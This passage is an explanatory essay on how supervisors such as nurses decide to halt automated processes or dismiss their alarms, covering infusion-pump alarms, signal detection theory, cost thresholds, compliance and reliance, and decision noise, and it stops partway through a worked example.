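# Human decisions to halt automated processes: noise, bias and what overrides reveal

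## What it means to halt an automated process or dismiss its alarm

Many processes in hospitals, factories, vehicles and software run automatically while a person watches and decides when to stop them or dismiss their alarms. Many machines log these decisions, and some researchers use the logs to judge which alarms deserve attention and which situations are dangerous.

A patient in intensive care may depend on noradrenaline, a drug that holds up blood pressure, which an infusion pump pushes into a vein at a set rate. When the pump's alarm sounds, the nurse can silence it and carry on with other work, check the line and the patient, or stop the pump. Stopping the pump can also be risky. Waterson and Bedner (2019), in *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times*, give noradrenaline a half-life in the blood of two to three minutes, so a long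 interruption can cause severe low blood pressure. If the line was blocked, the drug that built up behind the blockage can then arrive all at once and drive the pressure far too high. The nurse can learn little from the sound of the alarm. On the pumps that Waterson and Bedner studied (both work for the manufacturer, Becton Dickinson), the alarm for a blocked line sounds the same whether the drug is noradrenaline or something much less urgent. In critical care, these pumps averaged 4.5 alarms per infusion.

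The nurse is the *supervisor*, the person who watches an automated process and can stop it or take over. A *halt* is a supervisor's decision to stop, suspend or take over the process. A *dismissal* is a decision to set the alarm aside and carry on. Checking an alarm is neither a halt nor a dismissal, though it may lead to one. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study of intensive care nurses, instead counted a response as effective if the nurse checked the alarm and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. It counted a response as ineffective if the nurse silenced, delayed, ignored or deactivated the alarm without looking into it. Nearly 58 per cent of responses were ineffective by that test. But the test measures whether nurses followed procedure, so it also counts a response as ineffective when a nurse silences an unimportant alarm without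 checking it.

People also supervise AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide supervision into monitoring and intervening, and treat the supervisor as a role that one person can combine with others. A radiologist who uses a system that reads scans and corrects errors in its reports is both user and supervisor. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same overlap in AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and ask their users for approval along the way.

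### The two meanings of "override"

Engineers and hospital staff often mean opposite things by overriding a machine. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on emergency stops, requires the stop function to override every other function of the machine, so overriding means halting. On an infusion pump, overriding can also mean dismissing a warning. The pumps in Waterson and Bedner's study hold a library of drugs with two kinds of dose limit. A hard limit forces the clinician to program a different dose, while a soft limit only produces a warning, which the clinician can override before running the infusion as planned.

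A nurse who stops an infusion pump and a nurse who confirms an unusually high dose despite its warning have both overridden the pump. The first thought the process too dangerous to continue, while the second thought the warning unnecessary. Suppose a hospital finds 60 overrides in 100 episodes of some condition. Staff judged the condition dangerous 60 times if the overrides were halts, but tolerable 60 times if they were dismissals. A ranking by "override rate" that pools the two will put the conditions that worry staff most beside those that worry them least, and anyone who applies a rule of thumb from one kind of record to the other will draw the opposite of the correct conclusion.

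The word "override" is also ambiguous in law. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the part of the EU's AI Act on human oversight, the supervisor of a high-risk AI system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and also to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button. Overriding the system's decision to give a drug works like a halt, whereas overriding its warning against the drug is a dismissal. Hospital pharmacies use the word in another sense. In *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of automated medicine cabinets, a nurse uses the override function by taking out a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order, whether or not an alarm has sounded.

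### Emergency stops and temporary interventions

An emergency stop suits a machine that is safe at rest, such as a saw or a press. Under ISO's rules, a single human action triggers the stop, the stop holds until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset must not itself restart the machine. The design must also let a person press the button without first considering the effects. ISO exempts machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce, and a noradrenaline pump has much in common with them. A nurse has to consider the effects before stopping the pump, because doing so may leave the patient worse off.

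Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, contrasts the emergency stop with a milder halt, the temporary intervention, in which the system stays active in the background, ready to take over again. For example, a driver whose car is parking itself sees small children coming, pauses the manoeuvre, and lets the car resume once they have passed. Herrmann's other example is the brake assistant in lorries, which is meant to prevent rear-end collisions. The assistant may brake when the driver does not want it to because a car has joined the motorway close in front, so some drivers switch it off where cars join the motorway and then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the assistant for a preset time would avoid the unwanted braking without leaving drivers unprotected for the rest of the journey.

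Herrmann argues that people tend to avoid an emergency stop when it causes a major interruption and a slow restart. Instead, they let the process run on and improvise around the problem. He gives examples rather than measured rates, but the mechanism is plausible, and it affects how halt counts should be interpreted. If two machines are identical except that one has a pause button and the other takes twenty minutes to restart, people will probably halt the first many times over small worries and the second only a few times, mostly over serious ones. The second machine's lower count would not be evidence that it runs more safely.

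### Valid alarms and actionable alarms

An alarm signals that a monitor has detected a condition classed as dangerous or possibly dangerous. OpenAnesthesia, a reference site for anaesthetists, distinguishes clinical alarms, which concern the patient's body, from technical alarms, which concern the equipment, such as a loose sensor or an empty pump. Most alarms sound when a measured value crosses a preset limit.

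A patient monitor's alarm can be correct even when nobody needs to act on it. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, avoid the words "true" and "false" because studies use them differently. They call an alarm *valid* if it correctly identifies the patient's physical state. A valid alarm is *actionable* if it led to a treatment or a bedside consultation, or if it should have done so but staff missed or misread it.

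The gap between the two can be enormous. Bonafide and colleagues filmed 40 patients in a children's hospital for 210 hours, and reviewers then judged the alarms one by one. Among patients with heart or lung failure in intensive care, 75.6 per cent of the alarms for clinical conditions were valid and 12.9 per cent were actionable. On a general ward the figures were 38.9 per cent and 1.0 per cent. Heart-rate alarms in intensive care are the starkest case, with 95.4 per cent valid and 1.0 per cent actionable. The monitor measured the heart rate correctly almost every time, and almost every time nobody needed to do anything about it. Oxygen alarms in the same unit had a lower share of valid alarms, 82.7 per cent, yet 38.6 per cent of them were actionable. (The team sought out patients with many alarms, so these are not averages for the hospital.)

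Definitions of an "actionable" alarm differ. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2020), which sets the standard for medical alarm systems, considers an alarm condition clinically actionable if a panel of experts would agree that somebody must act in time to prevent harm. Acting can include examining the patient or changing an alarm limit that does not suit the patient. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, wanted to label millions of alarms from a German university hospital, too many for a panel to review. They call an alarm actionable if staff actually intervened within a certain time, and they do not count examinations or changes of limits as interventions.

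Counting an alarm as actionable only when staff acted is practical, but it makes every alarm they wrongly ignored nonactionable by definition, so no analysis of the labels can reveal a mistaken dismissal. The panel in the IEC's definition and the clause in Bonafide and colleagues' definition about alarms that should have led to action avoid this problem. Both require someone to assess the patient's state independently of what the nurse did.

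### Four outcomes, and why most alarms can be wrong

Here, *danger* means the expected harm from letting the process run, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. A supervisor halts the process when the danger she perceives passes some threshold. Danger comes in degrees, but if we treat some episodes as dangerous enough to warrant a halt and call the rest harmless, every decision falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the episode was dangerous and whether she halted the process.

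| | Supervisor halts | Supervisor lets it run |
|---|---|---|
| **Episode is dangerous** | Right halt | Missed danger |
| **Episode is harmless** | Needless halt | Rightly left alone |

The *hit rate*, written *s*, is the share of dangerous episodes in which the supervisor halts the process. The *false-halt rate*, *f*, is the share of harmless episodes in which the supervisor does so. Suppose a nurse halts in 16 of 20 dangerous episodes and 10 of 200 harmless ones. Then *s* is 80 per cent and *f* is 5 per cent. The share of halts that were needless is much higher than *f*, at 10 of 26, or 38 per cent.

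The monitor also has four possible outcomes, since it can sound or stay silent when the condition is present or absent. Its hit rate is called sensitivity, and its specificity is the share of normal cases in which it stays silent. The *positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that sound when the condition is present. This is the figure that matters to a nurse who has just heard an alarm, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is.

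Take a detector with 95 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, for a condition present 1 per cent of the time, and let it make 10,000 checks. The condition is present in 100 of them, and the detector sounds in 95. It is absent in the other 9,900, and the detector sounds in 5 per cent of those, which makes 495. So there are 590 alarms, of which 95 are right:

positive predictive value = 95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16 per cent

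An excellent detector is therefore right in only about one alarm out of six. The same detector would be right in 68 per cent of its alarms if the condition were present in 10 per cent of checks, and in about 2 per cent if it were present in one check in a thousand. This is one reason to expect staff on a quiet ward to dismiss more alarms than staff in intensive care, even with identical monitors and equally good judgement.

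If the nurse dismisses all 590 alarms, she is right 495 times, or 84 per cent of the time, but she misses 95 of the 100 real cases. The condition is sixteen times as likely as usual when the alarm sounds. An alarm can therefore be well worth having even if nurses dismiss it often and are usually right to do so.

### Can a log of halts and dismissals serve as a map of danger?

On such a map, the conditions in which supervisors most often halt the process would be the most dangerous, and the alarms they dismiss most often would be the safest to remove. The idea has some merit, because supervisors see things that sensors do not, and a pattern across many supervisors is informative. Herrmann suggests that if drivers suspend the brake assistant every time they approach a motorway access, somebody should change its settings for those places. That seems right, though the drivers have mapped where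 the assistant brakes needlessly, not where there is a risk of collision.

Researchers already use dismissals and overrides as evidence about alert accuracy and clinicians' preferences. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) tests a system that raises an alert when a patient's treatment looks unusual, and finds that the share of true alerts ranges from 25 per cent for weaker alerts to 66 per cent for stronger ones. To show that this is good, the paper compares it with published dismissal rates of 49 to 96 per cent for drug-safety alerts, assuming that these closely approximate false-alert rates. But it also acknowledges that tired clinicians may dismiss important alerts along with unimportant ones, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) goes further and proposes training clinical AI on clinicians' overrides as signals of what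 they prefer.

A person can dismiss an alert without thinking it is wrong. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* lists reasons such as the doctor already knowing of the problem or monitoring the effects of a drug combination. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* adds duplicate messages and bad timing, and advises managers not to rely on a single override rate. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease in 742 of 1,243 firings. In 650 of those overrides, the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Their choice doesn't show whether they then did so, but few of them were rejecting the alert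 as false.

Alarm logs are also incomplete. *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit* could not give a positive predictive value because its logs did not record whether an alarm was true or whether treatment followed. Many alarms end before anyone could plausibly decide anything. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms in a newborn unit in Kenya, of which 87 per cent lasted 30 seconds or less. The IEC also allows a system to stop processing the signal behind an alarm that staff have paused or turned off. If it does, the log has no entry for that condition, even if the patient still has it.

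## How a supervisor decides to halt

A supervisor usually has to decide before she knows whether the process is dangerous. If the blood pressure of a patient on noradrenaline jumps, the pump may be delivering too much of the drug, or the patient may have coughed. In the standard model of such decisions, the supervisor uses uncertain evidence to estimate the probability of danger, and halts the process if that probability is above a threshold. Few nurses do this calculation consciously, but the model gives the best decision for a stated weighting of the harm from a needless halt against the harm from a missed danger, and researchers can then measure how far people depart from it. The model assumes that the supervisor is able to act. Gaube and colleagues point out that she needs enough understanding to recognise when to intervene, and enough control over the system to do it.

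### How costs set the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the episode is dangerous. A needless halt costs C_F, which for an infusion pump includes the harm from interrupting the drug. A missed danger costs C_M, the harm that a halt would have prevented. Right decisions cost nothing. If the supervisor lets the process run, the expected cost is p × C_M, which is the danger as defined earlier. If she halts it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Halting is therefore better when

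p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a needless halt causes a loss of 1 and a missed danger causes a loss of 19, the supervisor should halt the process when the probability of danger is above 1/20, or 5 per cent. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. At a probability of 10 per cent, the average loss is 1.9 if she lets the process run and 0.9 if she halts it. At 3 per cent, the figures are 0.57 and 0.97, so she should let it run.

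With a threshold this low, a supervisor who follows the rule perfectly will still make many needless halts. When the probability of danger is just above 5 per cent, about 19 halts in 20 are needless, though all are correct given what she knew. The threshold should be higher for a pump that is risky to stop. If missing a danger is only three times as bad as halting needlessly, the threshold is 25 per cent. Supervisors also disagree about how bad each error is, so their thresholds differ even when they see the same evidence.

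*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives an example from breast cancer screening. A radiologist who orders further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5 per cent might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. A threshold of 2 per cent might catch 95 of the cancers but alarm 50 of the healthy women. If 100 of 2,000 women have cancer, the lower threshold would find 15 more cancers and alarm 570 more healthy women, or 38 for each extra cancer. It is the better choice only if missing a cancer is more than 38 times as bad as alarming a healthy woman.

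### Signal detection theory

Two supervisors can have the same threshold for halting and still differ greatly in how well they tell dangerous episodes from harmless ones. Signal detection theory measures this ability separately from the threshold.

The theory treats the evidence as a single number, with higher values pointing towards danger. Swets and colleagues illustrate it with the pressure inside the eye, which tends to be higher in people with glaucoma. In their made-up figures, normal eyes range from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will miss some diseased eyes and misdiagnose some normal ones. A lower cutoff catches more disease but also produces more false diagnoses. To reduce both errors at once, the doctor needs evidence that overlaps less between the two groups.

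In its simplest form, the theory assumes that the evidence follows one bell curve in harmless episodes and another, of the same width, in dangerous ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the *sensitivity*, d′. A supervisor with a d′ of 0 is guessing, and one with a d′ of 5 is almost never wrong. The *criterion*, c, is the point on the evidence scale above which she halts, measured from midway between the peaks. A positive c means that she is reluctant to halt, and a negative c that she halts readily. The hit rate and the false-halt rate are then

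s = Φ(d′/2 − c)

f = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Researchers usually know s and f and work backwards, using z, the inverse of Φ:

d′ = z(s) − z(f)

c = −½ × [z(s) + z(f)]

The nurse in the earlier example halted in 80 per cent of dangerous episodes and 5 per cent of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 2.49 and a criterion (c) of 0.40. She is good at recognising danger and somewhat reluctant to halt. If she had the same d′ but a c of −0.40, she would halt in 95 per cent of dangerous episodes and 20 per cent of harmless ones.

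The best criterion depends on the costs and on *b*, the share of all episodes that are dangerous:

c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − b) × C_F / (b × C_M)]

In the example, 20 of 220 episodes were dangerous. If a needless halt counts as 1 and a missed danger as 19, the best criterion is −0.26, the point on the evidence scale where the probability of danger reaches 5 per cent. At that criterion the nurse would halt in 93 per cent of dangerous episodes and 16 per cent of harmless ones. Her needless halts would rise from 10 to about 32, but she would miss one or two dangers instead of 4, and the weighted total of her errors would fall from 86 to 58.

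Her actual criterion of 0.40 would be right if a missed danger were only 3.7 times as bad as a needless halt. It would also be right if a missed danger were 19 times as bad but only about 2 per cent of episodes were dangerous. So she may be misjudging the costs or how common danger is, and nobody could tell which from her halting rates alone.

Signal detection theory, usually associated with faint signals, also applies when a supervisor can read the evidence perfectly but is unsure what it means. In *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, written under contract to NASA, O'Brien and Feldman compare an operator reading a cooling system's temperatures with someone guessing from a height of 5 feet 6 inches whether a person is a man or a woman. In both cases the number is clear but could come from either category. They cite a 1971 experiment in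 which people classified heights this way, and the responses fitted a fixed cutoff better than one that varied at random.

### The alarm as a second source of evidence

A supervisor with an alarm has two sources of evidence, the alarm and her own observations. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, model them as two noisy channels that are partly correlated. The correlation limits how much the second channel can add. If each source has a d′ of 1.5 and their errors are independent, combining them perfectly gives a d′ of 2.12 (√(1.5² + 1.5²)). If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined d′ is 1.73, and if the errors always coincide, it stays at 1.5. A nurse who confirms a low-oxygen alarm by reading the number on the same monitor is close to that last case, because a loose sensor would corrupt both, and she would learn more by looking at the patient.

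O'Brien and Feldman asked participants to use four gauges and an automated adviser to judge whether a system was working. The gauges together had a d′ of 1.30, and the adviser's d′ ranged from 0.19 to 2.77. Performance improved at an increasing rate as the adviser got better, so participants can't have used only the gauges or only the adviser. The data could not show whether they combined the two or followed whichever was better.

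Designers usually set an alarm to best balance its own hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one for the alarm and the person together, whose joint performance depends heavily on how the person responds. They conclude that designers should account for the operator's workload. A sensitive alarm may suit a nurse with one patient, who may have time to investigate it every time, but can be worse for a nurse with six, who may not.

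### Moving the criterion after an alarm

The detector in the earlier example, with 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity, raises the probability of the condition from 1 to 16 per cent when it sounds and lowers it to 0.05 per cent when it stays silent. If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a needless halt, a nurse who has no other evidence should halt at every alarm, even though five in six are false. Halting at all 590 alarms causes 495 needless halts, while dismissing them all misses 95 dangers, which is as bad as 1,805 needless halts. If a missed danger is only three times as bad, those 95 misses are equivalent to 285 needless halts, and dismissing every alarm is the better policy.

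A nurse usually has some evidence of her own. In the *contingent-cutoff model*, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985, the supervisor lowers her criterion after an alarm, so that she halts on weaker evidence, and raises it while the alarm is silent. The formula for the best criterion still applies, but b becomes the probability of danger given the alarm or given its silence. For a nurse with a d′ of 2.49, costs of 1 and 19, and evidence independent of the detector's, the best criterion is −0.52 after an alarm and +1.85 during silence. She would halt in 96 per cent of the dangerous episodes and 23 per cent of the harmless ones after an alarm, and in 27 per cent and 0.1 per cent during silence.

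People shift their criterion in the right direction in response to an automated aid, but not far enough. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) ran three experiments in which a total of 113 participants judged whether speckled images contained more orange or more blue. An automated aid gave its judgement first, and participants knew it was right 93 per cent of the time. If we treat orange as the signal, the best criterion was −1.19 after the aid said orange and +1.19 after it said blue. Participants' estimated average criteria were −0.54 and +0.60, about half the ideal shift.

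As a result, people overruled the aid too often when it was right. For someone with a d′ of 2, roughly the unaided level in these experiments, a criterion of −0.54 means rejecting about 6 per cent of the aid's correct "orange" judgements. At −1.19, the figure would be between 1 and 2 per cent. The aid raised the hit rate from about 82 to 90 per cent and lowered the false-alarm rate from about 14 to between 8 and 10 per cent, but participants would have done better still by copying it every time. In two of the experiments the aid also rated the strength of its evidence, but people did no better with the ratings. A points system that rewarded correct answers did not clearly help either.

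Another model fitted the data equally well. In it, people who disagree with the aid defer to it with some fixed probability, however strong their own evidence is. If people instead shift a criterion, they overrule the machine mainly when their own evidence is strong, so an override is more informative about the situation than it would be if they deferred at random. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the shifting criterion because the other model fitted best when it assumed that people's rates of deferring were spread evenly from never to always, which they find implausible. They suggest varying the strength of the signal to tell the two models apart.

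People can also give a warning too much weight. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants adjusted partly to how valid the warnings were, but they kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment. *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (Maltz and Meyer, 2001) found a different result in a task much closer to halting a process. Participants saw a green or red cue, then a brief temperature reading, and decided whether to continue or halt production. They earned rewards for producing when the system was intact and incurred heavy penalties for producing at dangerous temperatures. They tended to ignore cues of low validity and relied only on highly valid ones, but having cues at all changed their general willingness to take risks. Adding an alarm to a process may therefore change how readily people halt it,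 even if they disregard the alarm.

### Halting now or waiting for more evidence

Besides halting the process or letting it run, a supervisor can often wait and look again. *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids Into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) describes the trade-off between accuracy and time in aircraft collision warnings. A warning just before the collision would almost always be right, but it would leave the pilot no time to turn away. An earlier warning leaves time but is less reliable, because the wind may shift or the other aircraft may change course. A supervisor who waits likewise gains accuracy but has less time to act.

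Suppose that a nurse can check the patient, that the check always reveals the truth, and that it costs 0.2 in lost time. If the episode is dangerous, the delay does extra harm of 1. With costs of 1 and 19 as before, an alarm that is right 16 per cent of the time gives these expected costs:

| Choice | Expected cost | Cost when p = 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Halt now | (1 − p) × 1 | 0.84 |
| Check first | 0.2 + p × 1 | 0.36 |
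| Let it run | p × 19 | 3.04 |

The nurse should check if the probability is between about 1 and 40 per cent, carry on with her work if it is lower, and halt at once if it is higher. Halting is still better than ignoring the alarm above 5 per cent, but at that threshold she should do neither if she can check quickly. If the delay would do harm of 5 instead of 1, the expected loss from checking is 1.0 at a probability of 16 per cent, and she should halt immediately. The best response therefore depends on how quickly harm builds up as well as how bad it could become.

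Air traffic controllers often wait for more information before responding to an alert. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) examines cases of this kind and others in which controllers acted independently of the alert. It argues that standard signal detection theory, which assumes one look and one decision, only partly explains this behaviour. If a controller has already turned an aircraft away, her lack of response to a later alert does not mean she thought the situation was safe.

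In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly people in a laboratory responded to warnings from a detector while working on a tracking task. They varied the warnings' positive predictive value, which is the proportion of warnings that are true. Bonuses and penalties rewarded accurate tracking and fast responses to warnings, so participants who interrupted their tracking to answer a false warning risked a loss. Participants responded quickly when most warnings were true and mostly slowly when few were. At middle-to-low values, response times fell into a short and a long cluster, so the average would have been close to few of the actual times.

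Getty and colleagues judged these strategies to be essentially optimal for the payoffs. A slow response to an unreliable alarm can therefore be a sensible way to protect other work, and response times alone cannot show that hospital staff suffer from alarm fatigue. But this was a preliminary experiment with explicit rewards. Nurses have no explicit payoffs, and they may misjudge both how often an alarm is true and how much harm a delay would cause.

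Waiting may also make the decision more accurate. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots steer a cursor while watching a display of nearby aircraft for possible collisions. One group of 12 had an alert that made as many false alarms as misses, and another 12 had one that made four times as many false alarms as misses. The second group distinguished real conflicts from harmless traffic much better, with a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that these pilots turned to the traffic display later, when the conflicts had developed further and were easier to judge. That can be only part of the explanation, since these pilots responded more slowly only under some conditions, by about a second. Wickens and Colcombe consider the large improvement partly unexplained.

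### Probability matching

When people can't check an alarm, many answer some alarms and ignore others. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms modelled on those in airliner cockpits. The alarms were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time and came in three levels of urgency. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, so if a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered roughly a quarter of them. The remaining 10 per cent or so answered all or none.

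The minority had the better kind of strategy, provided they chose the right extreme. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true and the supervisor cannot tell which. If she answers 25 at random, she will on average answer 6.25 true alarms and 18.75 false ones, and miss the other 18.75 true ones.

| Policy | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a needless response costs 1 and a missed danger 19 |
|---|---|---|
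| Answer none | 25 | 475 |
| Answer 25 at random | 37.5 | 375 |
| Answer all | 75 | 75 |

Matching is never the best policy in the table. When the two errors are equally bad, the supervisor should ignore every alarm, and when missed dangers are much worse, she should answer every one. This holds for any costs. If *r* is the share of alarms that she answers at random, the expected cost per alarm is

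r × (1 − p) × C_F + (1 − r) × p × C_M

This is a straight line in *r*, so its lowest point lies at one end unless *p* exactly equals the threshold. The line is then flat, and answering all, none or any number in between gives the same loss. When *p* is close to the threshold, the line is nearly flat, so matching adds little loss.

Matching is a mistake only if the choice of alarms is random. A supervisor who can recognise the true alarms and answers only those will also answer 25 per cent, without error. Bartlett and McCarley class the experiment by Bliss and colleagues as one in which people had no access to the raw data, so the students had little basis for choosing well. A nurse who can see the patient often has a much better basis. If a ward answers a quarter of its alarms, its staff may be responding at random or showing excellent judgement.

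People also match probabilities in simpler tasks. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe a general tendency to spread choices across options even when this lowers the total reward, and they note that some researchers consider it an instinctive response based on rules of thumb. If supervisors behave this way, their response rates will follow how often each alarm is true (its positive predictive value), however severe the harm. They would answer an alarm for a trivial fault more often than an alarm for cardiac arrest if the first were more often true.

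### Compliance and reliance

A supervisor can trust an alarm in two ways. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds. *Reliance* is staying passive while it is silent, trusting it to detect any danger. A nurse who hurries to every alarm but keeps checking the monitor between alarms has high compliance and low reliance.

In theory, a supervisor's compliance with an alarm should depend on its positive predictive value, and reliance on its negative predictive value, which is the probability that all is well when the alarm is silent. If an alarm gives many false warnings but never misses a real problem, a rational supervisor will doubt it when it sounds and trust it completely when it is silent.

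In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some students had no alarm and some had a perfect one. A third group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but sounded for only 8 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

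Misses reduced reliance but not compliance. Students whose alarm missed failures watched the gauge closely and accepted the alarm's silence in only 5 per cent of the trials in which it missed a failure. When the alarm sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with the perfect alarm. False alarms reduced compliance, as the theory predicts, but they also reduced reliance. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true one. They tracked the target worse than students with the perfect alarm even while their alarm was silent, apparently because they were watching the gauge when they could safely have ignored it. They also detected failures less accurately than students who had no alarm.

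Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. False alarms are more noticeable and annoying than misses, so people may come to regard the whole system as unreliable without distinguishing between the two kinds of error. The constant interruptions may also be disruptive in themselves. Or the students may have glanced at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster, though their slow responses count against this. The experiment was small, with about eight students in each group, and its imperfect alarms were extreme because each made only one type of error.

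Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, removed this last limitation. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for the number 3, after a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". Both cues were sometimes wrong. The researchers measured compliance and reliance as shifts in the criterion:

compliance = c without cues − c after a red cue

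reliance = c after a green cue − c without cues

A value of zero means the cue did not affect the person's willingness to report a threat. When the researchers held the red cue's accuracy at 90 per cent and varied the green cue's between 75 and 95 per cent, compliance did not change significantly. When they held the green cue's accuracy at 90 per cent and varied the red cue's, reliance did change. Students whose red cue was right 95 per cent of the time relied on the green cue, but those whose red cue was right 75 per cent of the time did not rely on the green cue at all.

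In both experiments, false alarms damaged both kinds of trust, while misses left compliance largely intact. The second experiment also casts doubt on the explanation that people simply fail to notice misses, because the green cue was as visible as the red one and the students learned after every trial whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so any loss of trust first makes them less willing to do nothing. In all four conditions, the students did worse than they would have by always following the cues, as in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments.

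The effect on a supervisor's other work is less settled. Making an alarm more sensitive produces more false alarms but fewer misses, and these changes can have opposite effects on that work. Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots steered better with the alert that gave more false alarms, presumably because it missed fewer conflicts and so they didn't have to watch the traffic display. In a report on four experiments with this kind of display, however, Colcombe concluded that higher false-alarm rates worsened performance on the other task. Wickens and Colcombe caution against extending their result to alarms that are mostly false. About 70 per cent of the alerts in their second experiment were true, a far higher share than on most hospital wards.

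High reliance frees the supervisor's attention for other work, but she then gathers little evidence of her own while the alarm is silent. Colcombe, reviewing earlier studies, notes that people who depend completely on an automated aid are very unlikely to notice the first event it misses. The supervisor then doesn't halt the process, because she has no reason to suspect anything is wrong. In the log, this looks the same as if she had watched closely and judged the process safe.

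## Noise: why similar cases get different decisions

Two nurses may respond differently to the same alarm from the same patient, and one nurse may respond differently on different days. *Noise* is this unwanted variation in decisions that should be the same. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein set out the theory in *Noise* (2021), and *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) applies it to radiotherapy.

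### Noise, bias and justified differences

Bias is the average of people's errors, and noise is how much the errors vary. If every nurse on a ward halts infusions a minute too late, the ward has bias and no noise. If half of them halt a minute too early and half a minute too late, the average timing is perfect but every decision is wrong. The two add up as follows:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

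The total is the same on both wards. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman suspects that noise is often the larger part.

Noise was larger than bias in *Inter-rater Agreement of Richmond Agitation Sedation Scale Assessments in Adult Patients*, which compared nurses' and investigators' scores for 79 patients on ventilators. The scale has ten levels, from unrousable to combative. The nurses' scores differed from the investigators' by 0.6 of a level on average, but in individual patients the difference could be nearly three levels one way or more than one and a half the other. The square of the average difference, which measures bias, is 0.36, and the variance around that average, which measures noise, is about 1.29, so noise made up more than three-quarters of the disagreement. Some of the noise came from the investigators, who also disagreed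 with each other.

Variation in decisions is noise only if the cases are alike in everything that matters. A nurse should hesitate longer before stopping noradrenaline than before stopping a drug the patient can safely do without for an hour. The right response to an alert can also depend on who receives it, so an anaesthetist who dismisses an alert and a junior doctor who heeds the same one may both be right. A participant in *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* points out that anaesthetists are always prescribing droperidol, prochlorperazine and ondansetron, while other doctors rarely prescribe droperidol and may need to stop and think.

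### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use *system noise* for all the variation among interchangeable people who judge the same cases, and they divide it by its source. *Level noise* arises because some people halt more than others on average. *Pattern noise* arises because people differ over which cases worry them. One nurse may react strongly to blocked lines and another to low oxygen, even if they halt equally often overall. *Occasion noise* is the part of pattern noise that comes from passing influences such as tiredness or hurry, and the rest is *stable pattern noise*. The variances add:

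system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, illustrate the difference between stable pattern noise and occasion noise with a doctor who sees two men with chest pain. He sends the first for an angiogram because the man is a farmer, and the doctor once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer. This is stable pattern noise, since he would do the same next week. The clinic is running late, so he tells the second man that he has strained a muscle, which is an example of occasion noise.

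A small example shows the arithmetic. Two nurses rate the urgency of two alarms from 0 to 10.

| | Low oxygen | Blocked line | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nurse A** | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| **Nurse B** | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| **Average** | 7 | 3 | 5 |

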